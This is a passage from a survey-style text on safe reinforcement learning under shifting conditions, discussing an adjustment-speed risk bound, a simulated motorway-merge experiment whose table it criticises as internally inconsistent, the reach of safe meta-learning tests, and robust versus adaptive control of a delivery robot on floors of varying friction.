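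On Safety Gymnasium tasks that included hidden parameters outside the training range, the method balanced reward and safety better than the baselines and added only a modest amount of computing time. The paper also proves a link between the model's prediction errors and the average cost per step. The constraint is weak for adaptation, though, because it limits the average cost over an infinitely long run. An agent that collided at each of its first 1,000 steps and then never collided again would have an average cost of zero.

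### When the task changes faster than the agent learns

A robot may also have to adapt again before it has finished adapting. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the risk of running a policy that suits the previous conditions:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe state})\;\le\;\alpha+L_z\,\Delta_z.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of a violation under the old conditions, $\Delta_z$ is the size of the change and $L_z$ is how sensitive safety is to it. With $\alpha=0.01$, $L_z=0.5$ and a change of 0.1, the probability of a violation can rise from 1 to 6 percent. The bound has the same form as the margin bound, but it applies to a probability instead of an expected cost.

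Without calculating $L_z$, the method estimates the current conditions from recent experience, forecasts them ten updates ahead, and compares the forecast change with changes the agent has recovered from in the past. If the forecast change is 0.6 and the agent has usually recovered from changes up to 0.4, the ratio of the two is 1.5. When the ratio is above 1, the method makes a safety filter stricter and adds a penalty to the reward.

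Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated motorway merge where traffic switches between regimes with different density, speed and aggressiveness. Each version trained for 20,000 steps with ten random seeds. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
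| No safety mechanism | 6.9 ± 0.7 | 8.4 ± 0.4 | 7.0 ± 0.5 |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 4.2 ± 2.7 | 6.0 ± 0.5 |
| Filter only | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 3.4 ± 1.7 | 3.1 ± 0.6 |
| Both | 4.4 ± 1.0 | 5.4 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 0.3 |

The numbers are hard to interpret. In the two middle rows, the worst 1,000 steps of a run contain fewer violations than the average 1,000 steps after a switch. This is impossible, so the published figures do not match their definitions. The traffic also switched with probability 0.5 at every step, so a regime lasted two steps on average and the 1,000 steps "after a switch" contained about 500 more switches. Tomashevskiy notes that the measures do not show recovery from an isolated change. He also does not report how well the cars completed the merge, and no version used an ordinary filter with a fixed threshold, so the benefit of the forecast remains unclear.

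### How far the meta-learning tests went

Researchers have tested safe meta-learning methods mostly on tasks close to those in training. The table starts with the most distant tests.

| Work | Test tasks | Position relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | Larger circles, more hazards and buttons | At or beyond the edge of the training ranges |
| Wang and colleagues | An obstacle of radius 1.2 after training on radii up to 1.0, in one scenario | Outside the range for size |
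| Moeini and colleagues | Goals and obstacles mostly near the edge instead of the centre | Region that training rarely sampled |
| | New speed limits for the running robots | Inside the range |
| Chen and colleagues | Poles of 0.2–1.0 m after pre-training at 0.6 m | Outside pre-training, but inside the range for later learning |
| Luo and colleagues | Changed dynamics, such as another joint without power | New tasks of the same kind |
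| Li and colleagues | 30 target speeds between 0 and 3 | Same range |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | 10 noise levels | Same distribution |
| Grbic and Risi (2020) | The same hazards and four goals | No new tasks |
| Daaboul and colleagues | Apparently the same arrangements of obstacles | No new tasks |

Cho and Sun's results are the clearest sign that a constraint can hold outside the training range, though only on average and after adaptation.

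### Adaptation or robustness?

The four methods for unfamiliar conditions differ in what they change on the new task:

| Method | What changes | Policy weights |
|---|---|---|
| SPiDR | Nothing, since the caution comes from training | Fixed |
| Kwon, Lamp and Feng | The filter's prediction model | Fixed |
| Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues | The dynamics estimate that the policy and filter use | Fixed |
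| Tomashevskiy | The filter's strictness, and the policy | Still learning |

A robust policy needs no data from the new task, but it protects against only limited change and gives up reward on every task. The delivery robot's constant thrust of 0.25 is unsafe on a floor with $\mu=0.2$. With a constant thrust of 0.2, the robot would be safe there, but it would cover 20 percent less distance on every other floor and would still be unsafe at $\mu=0.19$.

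An adaptive robot can do better by applying a thrust of 0.1 for the first second and working out the friction from its speed. On the floor with $\mu=0.2$, it then drives at exactly 1 m/s and covers 19.5 metres without incurring any cost. On a dry floor, the cautious start shortens its distance by less than a metre. This robot is safe on any floor with $\mu$ of at least 0.1.

An agent that adapts can still violate the constraint if it adapts too rarely. If the robot starts at 0.25 on the floor with $\mu=0.2$ and corrects itself after one second, it incurs a cost of 1, which is within its limit of 2. If it updates only after complete episodes, as gradient-based methods do, it incurs a cost of 20 in the first episode.

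The case for adaptation is weaker when the agent meets danger before it has enough data to adapt, as the robot did when it drifted into a wall because its prior was narrow and wrong. The agent has to rely on robustness until it has enough data, and how long that takes depends on how quickly ordinary safe motion reveals the difference between the new task and the training tasks.

The two approaches can work together. Ni and Kamgarpour list SPiDR among the algorithms that could supply their common safe policy, and As and colleagues propose combining simulation-trained policies with safe online exploration. A pessimistically trained policy would provide a safety margin for the first trials, and measurements on the real task would then show how much less cautious the robot can be.
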